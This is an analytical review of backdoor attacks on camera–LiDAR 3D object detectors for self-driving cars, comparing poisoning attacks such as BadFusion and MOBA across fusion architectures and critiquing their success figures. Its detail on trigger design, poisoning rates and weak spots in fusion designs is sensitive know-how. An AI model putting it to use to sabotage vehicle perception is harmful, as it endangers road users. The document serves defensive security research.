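# Whether camera–LiDAR fusion limits backdoors in 3D object detection

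## Fused 3D detectors and the backdoor threat

A 3D object detector is a neural network that uses a driving system's sensor readings to estimate the position, size, orientation and class of nearby objects, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Some detectors use only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, while fused detectors also use camera images. Both kinds learn from large collections of annotated driving scenes, and anyone who supplies some of those scenes can tamper with them to plant a backdoor. A detector with a backdoor works normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in its input. It then underestimates an object's size, misses it or mislabels it. The question is whether adding camera images to LiDAR limits what such a backdoor can do.

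In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a LiDAR-only detector on poisoned data, then drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards a sedan with a cargo bag on its roof. The detector missed the sedan in 96% of the scans that contained the bag, but performed almost like a clean detector without it. A camera would have captured an ordinary picture of a sedan with luggage, and a detector with access to that picture might still have detected the sedan. This is uncertain because a fused detector learns how to use its camera from the same training set that the attacker has poisoned.

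### What the sensors measure and what the detector returns

A LiDAR sends out infrared pulses at many angles and detects the echoes. Each echo becomes a point with three spatial coordinates and usually an intensity, a measure of how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. The points from one scan form a point cloud. LiDAR measures distance precisely, by day and by night. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, also list its weaknesses: point clouds are sparse and uneven; heavy rain, fog and snow disturb them; and a surface that returns no signal looks the same as empty space.

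An image is a dense grid of coloured pixels. It shows texture, markings and outlines that a LiDAR scan mostly lacks, but it does not measure distance directly. A small sticker on a car covers many pixels but may catch only a handful of laser points. This is why early LiDAR attacks needed bulky objects as triggers, as Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *BadFusion*. The two sensors tend to fail under different conditions, which is a good reason to combine them and also why people hope fusion will improve security.

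For each object, the detector outputs a 3D box, a class and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe the box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. Training annotations give boxes and classes in the same form, so an attacker who wants the detector to predict undersized boxes for cars can supply scenes in which cars are annotated with such boxes.

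### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The attacker adds the trigger to the point cloud, the image or both in a small share of the training samples. For a resizing attack, the attacker also changes the annotations so that the triggered object's box is too small or too large. For a disappearance attack, the attacker can delete the box, as Zhang and colleagues did. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue in *BadFusion* that deletion works badly because a missing box gives the training nothing to optimise, so they move the box away from the car instead. Deletion cannot work badly for every detector, however, given the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report with it. These attacks are called dirty-label because they falsify annotations, whereas clean-label poisoning, which Parsons and Li used in *Mirage* (2026), leaves them correct.

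The developer then trains the detector as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned samples, without the attacker's involvement. Once the detector is on the road, the attacker activates the backdoor by placing a physical version of the trigger on a vehicle.

For a fused detector, training on the mixture amounts to this:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,c,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x,c),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x',c',y^*)\in D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(x',c'),\,y^*\big)$$

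Here $x$ is the point cloud, $c$ the image, $y$ the correct annotation and $f_\theta$ the detector with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ measures how far the predicted boxes and classes are from the annotated ones. In the second sum, $x'$ and $c'$ are the inputs of a poisoned sample and $y^*$ is the annotation the attacker wants the detector to learn. With a LiDAR-only trigger, the image stays clean, so $c' = c$; *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) gives this version. With a camera-only trigger, as in *BadFusion*, $x' = x$.

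Training lowers a single total loss over clean and poisoned samples, so the developer never sees the two sums separately. At a poisoning rate of 15%, 15 of every 100 terms in that loss come from poisoned samples. The clean and poisoned terms hardly conflict, because only the poisoned samples contain the trigger. A sufficiently flexible network can lower both by returning correct boxes without the trigger and false ones with it, so a backdoored detector can pass an ordinary accuracy test.

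The formula also shows why a second sensor does not automatically protect against backdoors. Suppose a poisoned sample has a trigger only in the LiDAR data, and the attacker has deleted a car's box from the annotation. The car is still clearly visible in the clean image, so the detector has to disregard what the image shows to get a low loss on this sample.

In an adversarial-example attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and looks for an input it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare their attack with earlier work of this kind, which hid a car from the detector by putting an object with a specially computed shape on the car's roof. Such a shape is uncommon and hard to build precisely. A backdoor attacker can use everyday luggage because the model learns to respond to it during training.

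Sensor spoofing interferes with the measurement itself. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes attackers who send laser signals to a victim's LiDAR so that a vehicle appears where there is none. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out in *MOBA*, this takes synchronised hardware and a line of sight during the attack, whereas a backdoor trigger can be a passive object. More importantly for fusion, a backdoored detector has learned how much weight to give each sensor partly from the attacker's data, while a spoofed one learned this from clean data. A fused detector that withstands spoofing may therefore still fail against a backdoor.

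### Counting success

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. A sample is a whole scene, which may contain many vehicles, so two attacks with the same poisoning rate can put triggers on quite different numbers of vehicles. Zhang and colleagues put triggers on two thirds of the vehicles in each poisoned scene, while Parsons and Li put one on a single car.

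Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects of a class and predicts fewer boxes where there is nothing, across the whole range of confidence thresholds; mAP is the mean over classes. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the annotated one enough. Parsons and Li, for instance, use a threshold of 0.7 for cars, where overlap is the shared volume of the two boxes divided by their combined volume. Clean mAP is the backdoored detector's score on data without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep high. Poisoned mAP is its score on data with the trigger. A successful attack lowers poisoned mAP because a badly shrunken box no longer overlaps the real car enough.

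The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, so its meaning depends on the attack. In a disappearance attack, it is the share of objects that vanish. The definitions are less clear for resizing attacks. *BadFusion* defines ASR as the ratio of box sizes decreased, and *MOBA* defines it as the proportion by which the box sizes are reduced. An ASR of 90% could therefore mean that nine in ten boxes got smaller or that the boxes lost 90% of their size. Neither wording sets a minimum shrinkage.

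A backdoor's success rate depends on the goal it is measured against. Parsons and Li tried to make a LiDAR-only detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. Their trigger succeeded in 73% of cases when a car had to appear in place of the person, and in 99% when the person only had to vanish from the output. A random ball of points, used as a control, reached 42% and 100%, so comparing the two triggers on disappearance alone would make the control look slightly better.

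The ASR also depends on which objects are tested. Zhang and colleagues count every vehicle in their test frames, so a car that the detector would have missed anyway adds to the ASR. *BadFusion* tests only cars that are easy to detect and that a clean model finds.

Most of these experiments use KITTI, a public dataset of real European traffic with paired images and point clouds. Researchers commonly split its 7,481 annotated frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Developers also train detectors on nuScenes, another public driving dataset with data from several sensors.

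### The LiDAR-only starting point

Attackers can also use public datasets to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues, who describe their work as the first on backdoors in LiDAR object detection, assume a company that trains its own detector but gathers some of its data from public collections or from owners of self-driving cars. A malicious contributor cannot interfere with training or see the clean data from other sources, but can submit altered scenes and later place an object on a car. The attacker wants to hide the car from an approaching vehicle, which would likely cause a rear-end collision. The suggested motives include insurance fraud and sabotage between competitors.

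Later work on fused detectors keeps most of this threat model. It drops one assumption, which is that the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's detector. (Parsons and Li list the 2022 attack among those that need no such knowledge. Its own threat model says otherwise.)

In the digital experiments, the trigger was a ball on the vehicle's roof, and the target was PIXOR, a detector that converts the point cloud into a grid seen from above. At a poisoning rate of 14%, a ball with a radius of 0.2 m hid 71% of the vehicles, one of 0.3 m hid 85%, and one of 0.4 m hid 92%. The ASR was above 50% even with only 2% of the samples poisoned, and above 70% with 6%.

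In the simulations, the often repeated summary of an ASR above 90% with a loss of clean accuracy below 10% applies to PIXOR with the largest ball. At the same poisoning rate, the attack's ASR was 83% on PointPillars and 63% on VoxelNet, two other widely used LiDAR detectors. The loss of clean accuracy is a drop in recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector finds. If the poisoning had also made the detector report cars that were not there, mAP would have reflected this but recall would not.

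The attack succeeded more often in the road tests than in the simulations, at 96% with the cargo bag and 97% with an exercise ball. The tests used one target sedan and one type of LiDAR, and the 187 scans with the bag came from repeated approaches to the same car. They are good evidence that the trigger works physically, but weaker evidence of how often it would work in varied traffic. In an analysis of the backdoored PIXOR model, points at the trigger's position on the roof lowered the detector's confidence that there was a car underneath, which gives some idea of how the trigger works.

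Zhang and colleagues discuss cameras in only a few sentences and report no experiment with them. They call sensor fusion a straightforward defence, because a system that combines results from several sensors might still detect the car. They add that camera and radar perception have their own weaknesses. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) demonstrates one for cameras, a backdoor that makes an image-based detector miss any object carrying the trigger. As future work, Zhang and colleagues propose a trigger that combines an object for the LiDAR with a coloured sticker for the camera.

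The defence suggested in the 2022 study aggregates the perception results of separate sensors. If the camera has its own detector, trained on honest annotations, its result is independent of the poisoned LiDAR. A single network trained on both sensors with one shared set of annotations doesn't guarantee this independence. The suggestion is therefore plausible for separately trained detectors, but leaves the question open for jointly trained networks.

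A year later, *BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the bulky roof object with small changes to the raw point cloud. According to Parsons and Li, the attack worked on several detector architectures and did not depend on a particular trigger shape.

Both attacks now serve mainly as baselines. Chaturvedi and colleagues rebuilt them for *MOBA* with a small flat trigger and tested them on real recordings. On three LiDAR-only detectors, the 2022 method reached 34% to 43% and *BadLiDet* reached 40% to 50%. These numbers are compatible with the earlier ones because the rebuilt attacks aimed to resize the car, whereas Zhang and colleagues had hidden it, and the trigger was far smaller than a cargo bag. If anything, they fit the older finding that a LiDAR trigger becomes less effective as it shrinks.

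### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that fusion limits backdoors could mean that attacks succeed less often against fused detectors. Testing this requires comparing a LiDAR-only detector with an otherwise similar fused one, using the same trigger, poisoning rate and attack goal. An attack success rate measured only on a fused detector doesn't show whether fusion helped, because a high rate might have been even higher without the camera, and a low rate may be due to a weak attack.

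Limiting backdoors could also mean making the attack harder to carry out. The attacker may still be able to hide nine cars in ten, but have to poison twice as many samples or use a trigger that is larger, harder to place or present in both sensors' data. The LiDAR-only results already show this kind of trade-off, since a bigger ball or more poisoned data raised the ASR. Adding a camera might increase the effort required without lowering the best achievable ASR. The combined trigger that Zhang and colleagues propose would count as extra effort, as would the special design that *BadFusion* needed because fusion weakened ordinary camera triggers.

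The claim could also mean that fusion helps detect attacks at run time. A fused detector may miss the car every time the trigger appears, while a separate check detects that the image and the point cloud support different objects and raises an alarm or hands over to a fallback. The detector's ASR would not change. The relevant measures are how often the check catches a triggered case and how often it interrupts a normal drive, since camera and LiDAR data also conflict in fog, in glare, or when a distant car has very few laser points on it.

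A detector with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% could be safer in use than one with an ASR of 60% if only the first is backed by a reliable check.

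## How detectors combine camera and LiDAR data

LiDAR data consist of points with positions in metres, while camera images consist of pixels in rows and columns, so a fused detector needs a rule for matching pixels to points. The stage at which the detector combines the two kinds of data determines what the clean sensor can still contribute once a trigger has corrupted the other one.

*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) distinguishes early fusion, which combines the data at the input, from deep fusion inside the network and late fusion of the finished detections. Researchers use these labels loosely. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) describes its method as early fusion, although the image passes through the convolutional layers of a 2D detector before it is combined with the point cloud. It is clearer to classify detectors by whether they combine points, feature maps, queries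 or boxes.

### Attaching image features to LiDAR points

MVX-Net extends VoxelNet, which divides space into small blocks called voxels and learns a description of the points in each. To add the camera, the detector has to find the image location that corresponds to each LiDAR point. It does so with a projection, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *EPNet*, write as $p' = M \times p$. In full, this is

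$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $(x,y,z)$ is the LiDAR point and $(u,v)$ is its position in the image. The $3\times4$ matrix $M$ comes from calibration and encodes the camera's position and orientation relative to the LiDAR, as well as how its lens maps directions to pixels. The factor $\lambda$ is the third entry of the product on the right, and dividing the product by $\lambda$ gives the pixel position.

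All points on one line of sight from the camera share a pixel, so the image alone is not enough to confirm how far away a LiDAR point is. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and its image centre at (600, 180) is mounted in the same place as the LiDAR, a point 2 m to the right, 1 m down and 20 m ahead lands on pixel (670, 215). A point 4 m to the right, 2 m down and 40 m ahead lands on the same pixel.

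In MVX-Net, the 2D detector's convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid of features, with 512 numbers at each location. The detector projects every LiDAR point into this grid, reads the 512 numbers there and compresses them to 16. It appends these to the seven numbers that already describe the point: three coordinates, the reflectance and three offsets from the centre of the points in the same voxel. The remaining layers work like those of a LiDAR detector, except that each point now has 23 numbers. They output a map of object scores and a map of box parameters. For cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI's validation set, adding the image features raised 3D average precision from 65.7% to 73.3%, so the detector uses the camera when the data are clean.

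Such a detector looks up an image feature for each LiDAR point, so it reads the image only where points land. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *BEVFusion* that with a 32-beam LiDAR, more than 95% of image features have no matching point and are dropped. Some of the image between the points still gets through indirectly, because each feature summarises a patch of pixels. Sindagi and colleagues also tried projecting whole voxels instead of single points, which was slightly less accurate, at 72.2%. They suggest extending this method to empty voxels, but the version they tested skips them. An object that returns no laser pulses therefore has no points or occupied voxels to which camera features can be attached.

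EPNet adds a gate that controls how much of the image feature each point receives:

$$w=\sigma\big(W\tanh(UF_P+VF_I)\big),\qquad F_{LI}=F_P\,\|\,wF_I$$

$F_P$ is the point's LiDAR feature and $F_I$ the image feature at its projected position. $U$, $V$ and $W$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\|$ concatenates the two features. Huang and colleagues introduced the gate to suppress image features corrupted by poor lighting or by objects blocking the view. The gate can weaken a corrupted image feature, but the LiDAR feature always passes at full strength. Because the LiDAR feature also helps determine $w$, poisoned training data could in principle train the gate to block image features wherever a LiDAR trigger appears, although this is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

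EPNet also has a training term called the consistency enforcing loss, $-\log(c\cdot\mathrm{IoU})$, where $c$ is the confidence in a predicted box and IoU (intersection over union) is the box's overlap with the annotated one. The term makes the network confident about boxes that match the annotation, even if the annotation is false. It does not compare the camera and LiDAR data, although it is easy to mistake for such a comparison.

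*Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Focals Conv-F, a detector that adds image features to LiDAR voxel features by summation. The detector uses image features to help predict which voxels are important, then adds them to the output features only at the positions it has marked as important. During training, voxels inside annotated boxes are treated as important. An attacker who deletes a car's box from a poisoned sample therefore also teaches the network that the car's voxels are unimportant, and the output receives no image features at unimportant positions. The false annotation can thus reduce the camera's contribution as well as make the detector miss the car.

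In all three detectors, later layers could still override a corrupted feature. On a car with a LiDAR trigger, most points have normal LiDAR features and all of them have normal image features, so the layers that combine these features have plenty of evidence for a car despite the strange cluster on the roof. Likewise, if the trigger is in the image, the point cloud still shows the car's shape. But a loss on the final boxes determines how the layers learn to weigh this evidence, and no term in that loss requires data from the two sensors to be consistent.

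### Joining two bird's-eye-view maps

A bird's-eye-view map is a grid seen from above, in which each cell holds the features for one patch of ground. BEVFusion builds one such map from each sensor and then joins them. The LiDAR map is straightforward, since the detector only has to flatten the 3D features along the height axis. The camera features have no known distance, so the network estimates one. For each image feature, it predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m and spreads the feature along its line of sight accordingly. With summation as the pooling step, the camera map is

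$$B_C(g)=\sum_{(i,d)\,\to\,g}\alpha_{i,d}\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is an image feature, $\alpha_{i,d}$ is the predicted probability that it belongs at distance $d$, and the sum covers every combination that falls into grid cell $g$. Six cameras produce about two million of these weighted copies per frame. Earlier code took more than half a second to sort them into the grid, and Liu and colleagues reduced this to 12 milliseconds.

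BEVFusion then stacks the two maps, so each cell contains features from both sensors, and passes them through convolutional layers. These layers combine each cell's features with those of its neighbours, which helps when a wrong distance estimate has put camera features slightly out of place. The output is a heatmap of object centres, along with each object's size, heading and velocity.

Every image feature reaches the map, whether or not a laser point landed on it. If a trigger corrupts the point cloud, all of the car's image features are still in roughly the right cells, so the convolutional layers have more clean evidence than in MVX-Net. But this design keeps all the features of a trigger in the image, while point attachment drops some of them. A camera trigger might also cause a new kind of error, because the network infers distance from the image and a corrupted image feature could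 move the camera's evidence for a car to the wrong part of the map.

The method of joining the maps also affects how far one sensor can outvote the other. Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2024), in *UniBEV*, compared stacking with averaging and with a learned weighting:

$$F=A_C\odot B_C+A_L\odot B_L$$

$B_C$ and $B_L$ are the camera and LiDAR maps. $A_C$ and $A_L$ each hold one weight per feature channel, and the two weights for a channel add up to 1. $\odot$ means multiplying each channel by its weight. Plain averaging sets every weight to one half.

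Suppose a channel responds to cars and both sensors would normally give it the value 0.8, but a trigger lowers the LiDAR value to 0.2. Averaging gives 0.5. If training has assigned the LiDAR a weight of 0.9 for this channel, the result is 0.26. Wang and colleagues warn that averaging can dilute the more reliable sensor with the less reliable one. This dilution would help against a backdoor only when the diluted sensor is the poisoned one. The learned weights are fixed after training, so they don't adjust when the two maps conflict.

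Even a favourable average doesn't guarantee that the detector will find the car. The layers that turn the joined map into boxes are trained on the same poisoned data, so they could learn to output no box for the car when that channel has a value of 0.5 and other traces of the trigger are present.

### Object queries that attend to both sensors

Other detectors combine camera and LiDAR data in object queries. A query is a list of numbers that represents one possible object. Using a mechanism called attention, the network compares each query with the sensor features, weights each feature by how well it matches, and updates the query with the weighted average. Finally, it converts each query into a box and a class.

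*TransFusion* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses LiDAR to choose the queries. The network converts the LiDAR map into a heatmap that scores every class in every cell, and the highest local peaks become queries. One attention layer turns these queries into initial boxes using LiDAR features alone. The next layer projects each box into the image, and the query attends to the image features around it, while a mask suppresses features further away. Because the query can use any feature in that region, the camera can contribute a lot even for a car with only a few laser points.

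The choice of queries is the weak spot. If a LiDAR trigger flattens the heatmap peak at a car, no query forms there, and the second layer never attends to the image for that car. Bai and colleagues' full design reduces this risk by averaging the LiDAR heatmap with one computed from both sensors. If the triggered LiDAR heatmap scores a car at 0.1 and the joint heatmap scores it at 0.7, the average of 0.4 may be enough for a query. In their ablation on nuScenes, the LiDAR-only version reached 60.0% mAP. Adding only the joint heatmap raised it to 61.6%, adding only the image attention raised it to 64.8%, and adding both raised it to 65.6%. Most of the camera's benefit on clean data therefore comes after the detector has proposed objects.

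TransFusion's final score for an object is the geometric mean of its heatmap score and the class probability from the last layer, so a very low value from either stage can be nearly enough to reject the object. For example, a heatmap score of 0.04 and a class probability of 0.9 give a final score of only 0.19. The image has its main influence in the last layer, so the camera can more easily help reject a false object than recover one that the heatmap missed.

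The training schedule could strengthen this asymmetry. Bai and colleagues train the LiDAR network and the first attention layer on point clouds alone for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, then train the fusion components for six more. If the data is poisoned, the LiDAR network could learn a LiDAR-only trigger during the first 20 epochs, when training includes no images that might counteract it. The nuScenes version also freezes the image network's weights, so a camera-only trigger would have to work through features that the poisoned samples cannot change. BEVFusion, by contrast, trains both sensor networks together with the rest of the detector, so the poisoned samples have some influence over all of them.

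Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Modal Transformer*, let the queries attend to both sensors at the same time. Their detector, CMT, starts its queries from a set of anchor positions in the scene, so a query does not depend on a peak in the LiDAR data. The network adds a code for 3D position to every feature, which lets it match features from the two sensors without projecting one onto the other. For an image feature, whose distance is unknown, the code covers a series of points along the line of sight. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) condenses the design into one formula:

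$$Z=f\big(Q,[X_L;X_C]\big)$$

$Q$ is the set of queries, $X_L$ and $X_C$ are the LiDAR and camera features, and $[\,;\,]$ joins them into one list. The function $f$ is the stack of attention layers, and $Z$ contains the updated queries. In standard attention, the weights over the joined list add up to 1, so more weight on LiDAR features leaves less for camera features.

The architecture allows a query at a car's position to put nearly all its weight on the image, which could let it find the car despite a corrupted point cloud, or to put almost no weight there. The training data determine which happens, although Yan and colleagues withhold one sensor in some training samples so that the network learns to work with either sensor alone.

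### Merging the boxes of separate detectors

Late fusion runs a complete camera detector and a complete LiDAR detector, then combines their boxes. Each detector can learn from its own data, and Pang and colleagues note that only the merging step needs paired and annotated scenes. This design is close to the defence that Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2022.

The system first has to determine which boxes describe the same object. According to *SoK*, a review of attacks on driving perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), it usually does this by projecting the LiDAR detector's 3D box into the image and measuring its overlap with the camera detector's 2D box. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two boxes as a match.

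The simplest merging rules then keep a box if either sensor's detector finds it, or only if both do. Assuming the camera detector is correct, these rules affect two LiDAR faults as follows.

| Fault in the LiDAR detector | Keep a box if either sensor reports it | Keep a box only if both sensors report it |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a real car | The camera's box survives, so the system recovers the car | The camera's box has no match, so the car stays missing |
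| It reports a car that is not there | The false car stays in the output | The false box has no match, so the system removes it |

Suppose a backdoor makes the LiDAR detector miss a triggered car 90% of the time, while the camera detector independently finds 90% of these cars. The system then misses 9% of them under the "either" rule and 91% under the "both" rule. The "both" rule is slightly worse than LiDAR alone because it also rejects cars that only the camera misses. It works better against false cars, however, and the designer has to choose a rule before knowing whether an attacker will hide cars or create false ones. Disagreement between the detectors can also serve as a warning.

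The "either" rule can recover a missing car only if the camera provides a usable 3D box, because a 2D box does not give the car's distance. Some detectors estimate 3D boxes from a single image, but *DepthFusion* (2025) describes the early ones as limited in capturing spatial information, so the recovered box could be in the wrong place.

Neither rule handles a resizing attack well. If both sensors report the car, the system keeps it, but neither rule determines which size estimate to use. If the LiDAR box has shrunk so much that it no longer overlaps the camera box enough to match, the system treats the two boxes as separate objects. The "either" rule then keeps both boxes, while the "both" rule removes the car. Mislabelling creates a similar problem when the system only matches boxes of the same class. If the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian as a car, the "both" rule drops the pedestrian.

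The "both" rule can also accept a false LiDAR object in front of or behind a real car. All points along a line of sight project onto the same pixel, so the false object can overlap the real car's box in the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a "frustum attack", which exploits this overlap with spoofed laser signals, compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including fused ones. The experiments did not involve a backdoor, but a backdoored LiDAR detector that predicted a car at the wrong distance could pass the same overlap test.

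In CLOCs, Pang and colleagues replace the fixed rules with a small neural network. The network scores each overlapping pair of boxes using the amount of overlap, the two confidence scores and the LiDAR box's distance from the sensor. Each LiDAR box then gets the highest score among its pairs. LiDAR boxes without a camera match remain candidates, because the LiDAR sometimes detects objects that the camera misses. Camera boxes without a LiDAR match do not produce a 3D box. This treatment of unmatched boxes differs from both rules in the table.

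CLOCs might recover a car that a LiDAR trigger has suppressed, because it uses the LiDAR detector's candidates before the low-confidence ones are filtered out. SECOND, one of the detectors tested with CLOCs, produces 70,400 candidates per frame. If the backdoor only lowers the confidence of a correctly placed box, a strong camera match could raise that confidence again. But CLOCs changes only the scores, so it can't correct a 3D box that the backdoor has shrunk or moved.

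The merging network could also learn from poisoned scenes, but it receives only four numbers per pair, not the image or the point cloud. It therefore has far less information for recognising a trigger than a network that combines raw features. It could still learn a harmful general rule, such as discarding cars that only the camera detects with confidence.

### The designs in current use and the designs tested

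Recent research mostly combines camera and LiDAR data inside the network. *A Light Perspective for 3D Object Detection* (2025) presents this as the newer approach and uses TransFusion as an example, and *PF3Det* (2025) places many state-of-the-art detectors in the same category. Late fusion, which combines the outputs of separate detectors, has become less common because the sensors interact so little. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of methods from 2017 to 2025, notes that late fusion cannot use relationships between the sensors' features and depends heavily on each detector's accuracy. The weak interaction limits accuracy, but it also keeps a clean camera detector independent of a poisoned LiDAR detector.

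Researchers still use bird's-eye-view fusion. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2026) uses it to combine images from three roadside cameras with a point cloud from roadside and vehicle LiDARs. These sources show what researchers are building, which may differ from what manufacturers install in cars.

The published backdoor tests on fused detectors use older designs that align camera features with projected LiDAR points. Chaturvedi and colleagues focus on these designs in *BadFusion*, citing MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F as examples. In *MOBA*, they also claim success against fused models with a LiDAR-only trigger. No published backdoor test appears to cover a detector that joins bird's-eye-view maps or uses object queries. Attacks on fusion are scarce in general, and only a few of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed targeted it.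 The attacks on fused 3D detectors listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* include adversarial objects, LiDAR spoofing and disturbed timing between the sensors, all of which act on the detector's input after training.

This gap matters most for camera-only triggers. *BadFusion* needed a special trigger design because point attachment discards most of the image. BEVFusion and CMT have no such step, so an ordinary camera trigger that fails on MVX-Net might work on them. The older results are a somewhat better guide for LiDAR-only triggers, because the newer designs also pass LiDAR features to the layers that predict the boxes. However, the newer designs give those layers more image evidence too, and no one has tested whether that makes a LiDAR-only trigger less effective.

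## Triggers present only in the point cloud

A trigger that exists only in the poisoned point clouds can control at least one fused detector, as Chaturvedi and colleagues showed in *MOBA* (material-oriented backdoor attack). When 15% of the training samples were poisoned and every training image was clean, the fused detector MVX-Net underestimated the size of triggered cars about as reliably as detectors without a camera did. At lower poisoning rates, the attack worked less well on MVX-Net than on VoxelNet, the LiDAR-only detector that MVX-Net extends, so an attacker may need to poison more samples when the detector also uses a camera. The results for attacks meant to make cars disappear are too unclear to compare the detectors.

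### How the experiment worked

The attacker in this scenario alters part of a public dataset and releases the altered version. The attacker must know the wavelength of the victim's LiDAR, because it affects how strongly a surface reflects the pulses. Manufacturers often list the wavelength in their data sheets.

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned samples from KITTI's training set by adding a small flat patch of simulated LiDAR points to a car's rear window and resizing or deleting the car's annotated box, depending on the attack's goal. They did not change the images, so the patch appears only in the point cloud.

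Glass returns few laser pulses, so a trigger made of a dense patch of points on the rear window stands out. Because MVX-Net attaches image features to every point, the trigger's points carried features of a normal rear window during training.

For the test, Chaturvedi and colleagues attached a reflective plate of about 20 by 30 cm, disguised as an ordinary car sign, to a car's rear window. They recorded about 500 synchronised camera–LiDAR samples with their own sensors, at various distances and angles, and annotated them by hand. They used KITTI only for training.

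The detectors were therefore trained on a simulated trigger and tested on a real one, which is a harder test than using the same digital patch for both. To bring the simulated trigger closer to the real one, the simulation estimates how strongly the plate reflects laser light, averaged over viewing angles, and puts fewer points on it when the car is further away. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested the attack without the reflection estimate and without the distance adjustment.

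### Resizing with and without a camera

MVX-Net and VoxelNet are reasonable to compare because they process the point cloud in similar ways. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for resizing on each. The sample counts are calculated from the 3,712 samples in KITTI's usual training split.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples (approx.) | VoxelNet, LiDAR only | MVX-Net, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
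| 5% | 186 | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 371 | 90% | 69% |
| 15% | 557 | 93.87% | 95.91% |

At 15%, the camera gave no visible protection. The attack reached 94.00% on SECOND and 90.23% on PointPillars, two other LiDAR-only detectors, so the fused detector had the highest ASR of the four. (The 93.50% in the paper's abstract is the average over all four, so it mostly describes detectors without a camera.)

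The camera didn't help much against weaker versions of the trigger either. Without the reflection estimate, the ASR was 84% on VoxelNet and 82% on MVX-Net. Without the distance adjustment, it was 79.59% on both. The two detectors were almost equally vulnerable, even though any correction from clean images should be easiest to see when the trigger is weak.

The result at a 10% poisoning rate is the best evidence that fusion forces the attacker to poison more samples. MVX-Net's ASR was 21 points below VoxelNet's, and about the same as VoxelNet's at 5%. Taken at face value, this means the attacker had to poison twice as many samples to succeed about 70% of the time. To reach 90%, the attacker needed at most 371 poisoned samples for VoxelNet and between 371 and 557 for MVX-Net. Perhaps MVX-Net needs more poisoned samples before it learns to disregard clean images, but the experiment did not measure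 how training changed its use of the camera.

The need for a higher poisoning rate matters more when the attacker has limited access to the dataset. An attacker who contributes a few hundred scenes to a much larger collection may be unable to reach that rate, but one who redistributes a whole dataset, as in *MOBA*'s threat model, can choose the rate and run the same program on more scenes. The main drawback for the second attacker is that poisoning more scenes creates more false annotations that a reviewer might notice.

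### How many cars the percentages represent

The percentages fit a test set much smaller than the roughly 500 recorded samples. An ASR of 95.91% matches 47 successes out of 49, and 93.87% matches 46 out of 49, if the figures are cut off after two decimal places instead of rounded. For separate viewing angles, Chaturvedi and colleagues report 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight behind and 96.42% from the right. These match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which add up to 46 of 49.

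The figure of 49 test cases is inferred from the published percentages, and the paper does not explain how 500 samples would have become 49. If the figure is correct, the detectors differ by a single case at 15% poisoning. Assuming the cases are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 86% to 99% for MVX-Net and 83% to 98% for VoxelNet. Even with 500 cases per detector, a gap of two percentage points could easily be chance.

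The 21-point gap at 10% is harder to dismiss, because with about 50 cases per detector its interval is roughly 5 to 36 points. At 5%, the interval runs from 14 points against MVX-Net to 23 points in its favour, so that comparison doesn't show which detector does better.

These intervals are probably too narrow, since many of the cases may be views of the same car. They also leave out variation between training runs. Two detectors trained on the same poisoned data from different random starting weights can differ, but Chaturvedi and colleagues report one value for each setting and no repeated runs. MVX-Net's ASR rose by only 4 points when the poisoning rate went from 5% to 10%, then by 27 points when it went from 10% to 15%. Repeating the training would show whether the larger rise is just variation between runs.

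The results by distance raise similar doubts. The full attack had an ASR of 100% at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range. In each of the three versions of the attack, the close-range and long-range values are identical, which suggests very few cases or an error in the table.

### What counts as a shrunken box

The definition of ASR for resizing is ambiguous, but the match with whole numbers of cases suggests that Chaturvedi and colleagues counted boxes that had become smaller, rather than averaging how much they had shrunk. The match doesn't show how much smaller a box had to be to count.

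The threshold for counting a box as shrunken was probably low. When Chaturvedi and colleagues tried the rebuilt 2022 attack on SECOND, they measured an ASR of 34% and a poisoned mAP of 87%. A detector's average precision can't be much higher than the share of cars it boxes correctly, so SECOND must have boxed at least roughly 87% of the triggered cars correctly, and no more than about 13% had a seriously wrong box. If 34% of the boxes counted as shrunken, around 21% of the cars counted as successful attacks even though their boxes were still accurate enough to pass as correct for mAP.

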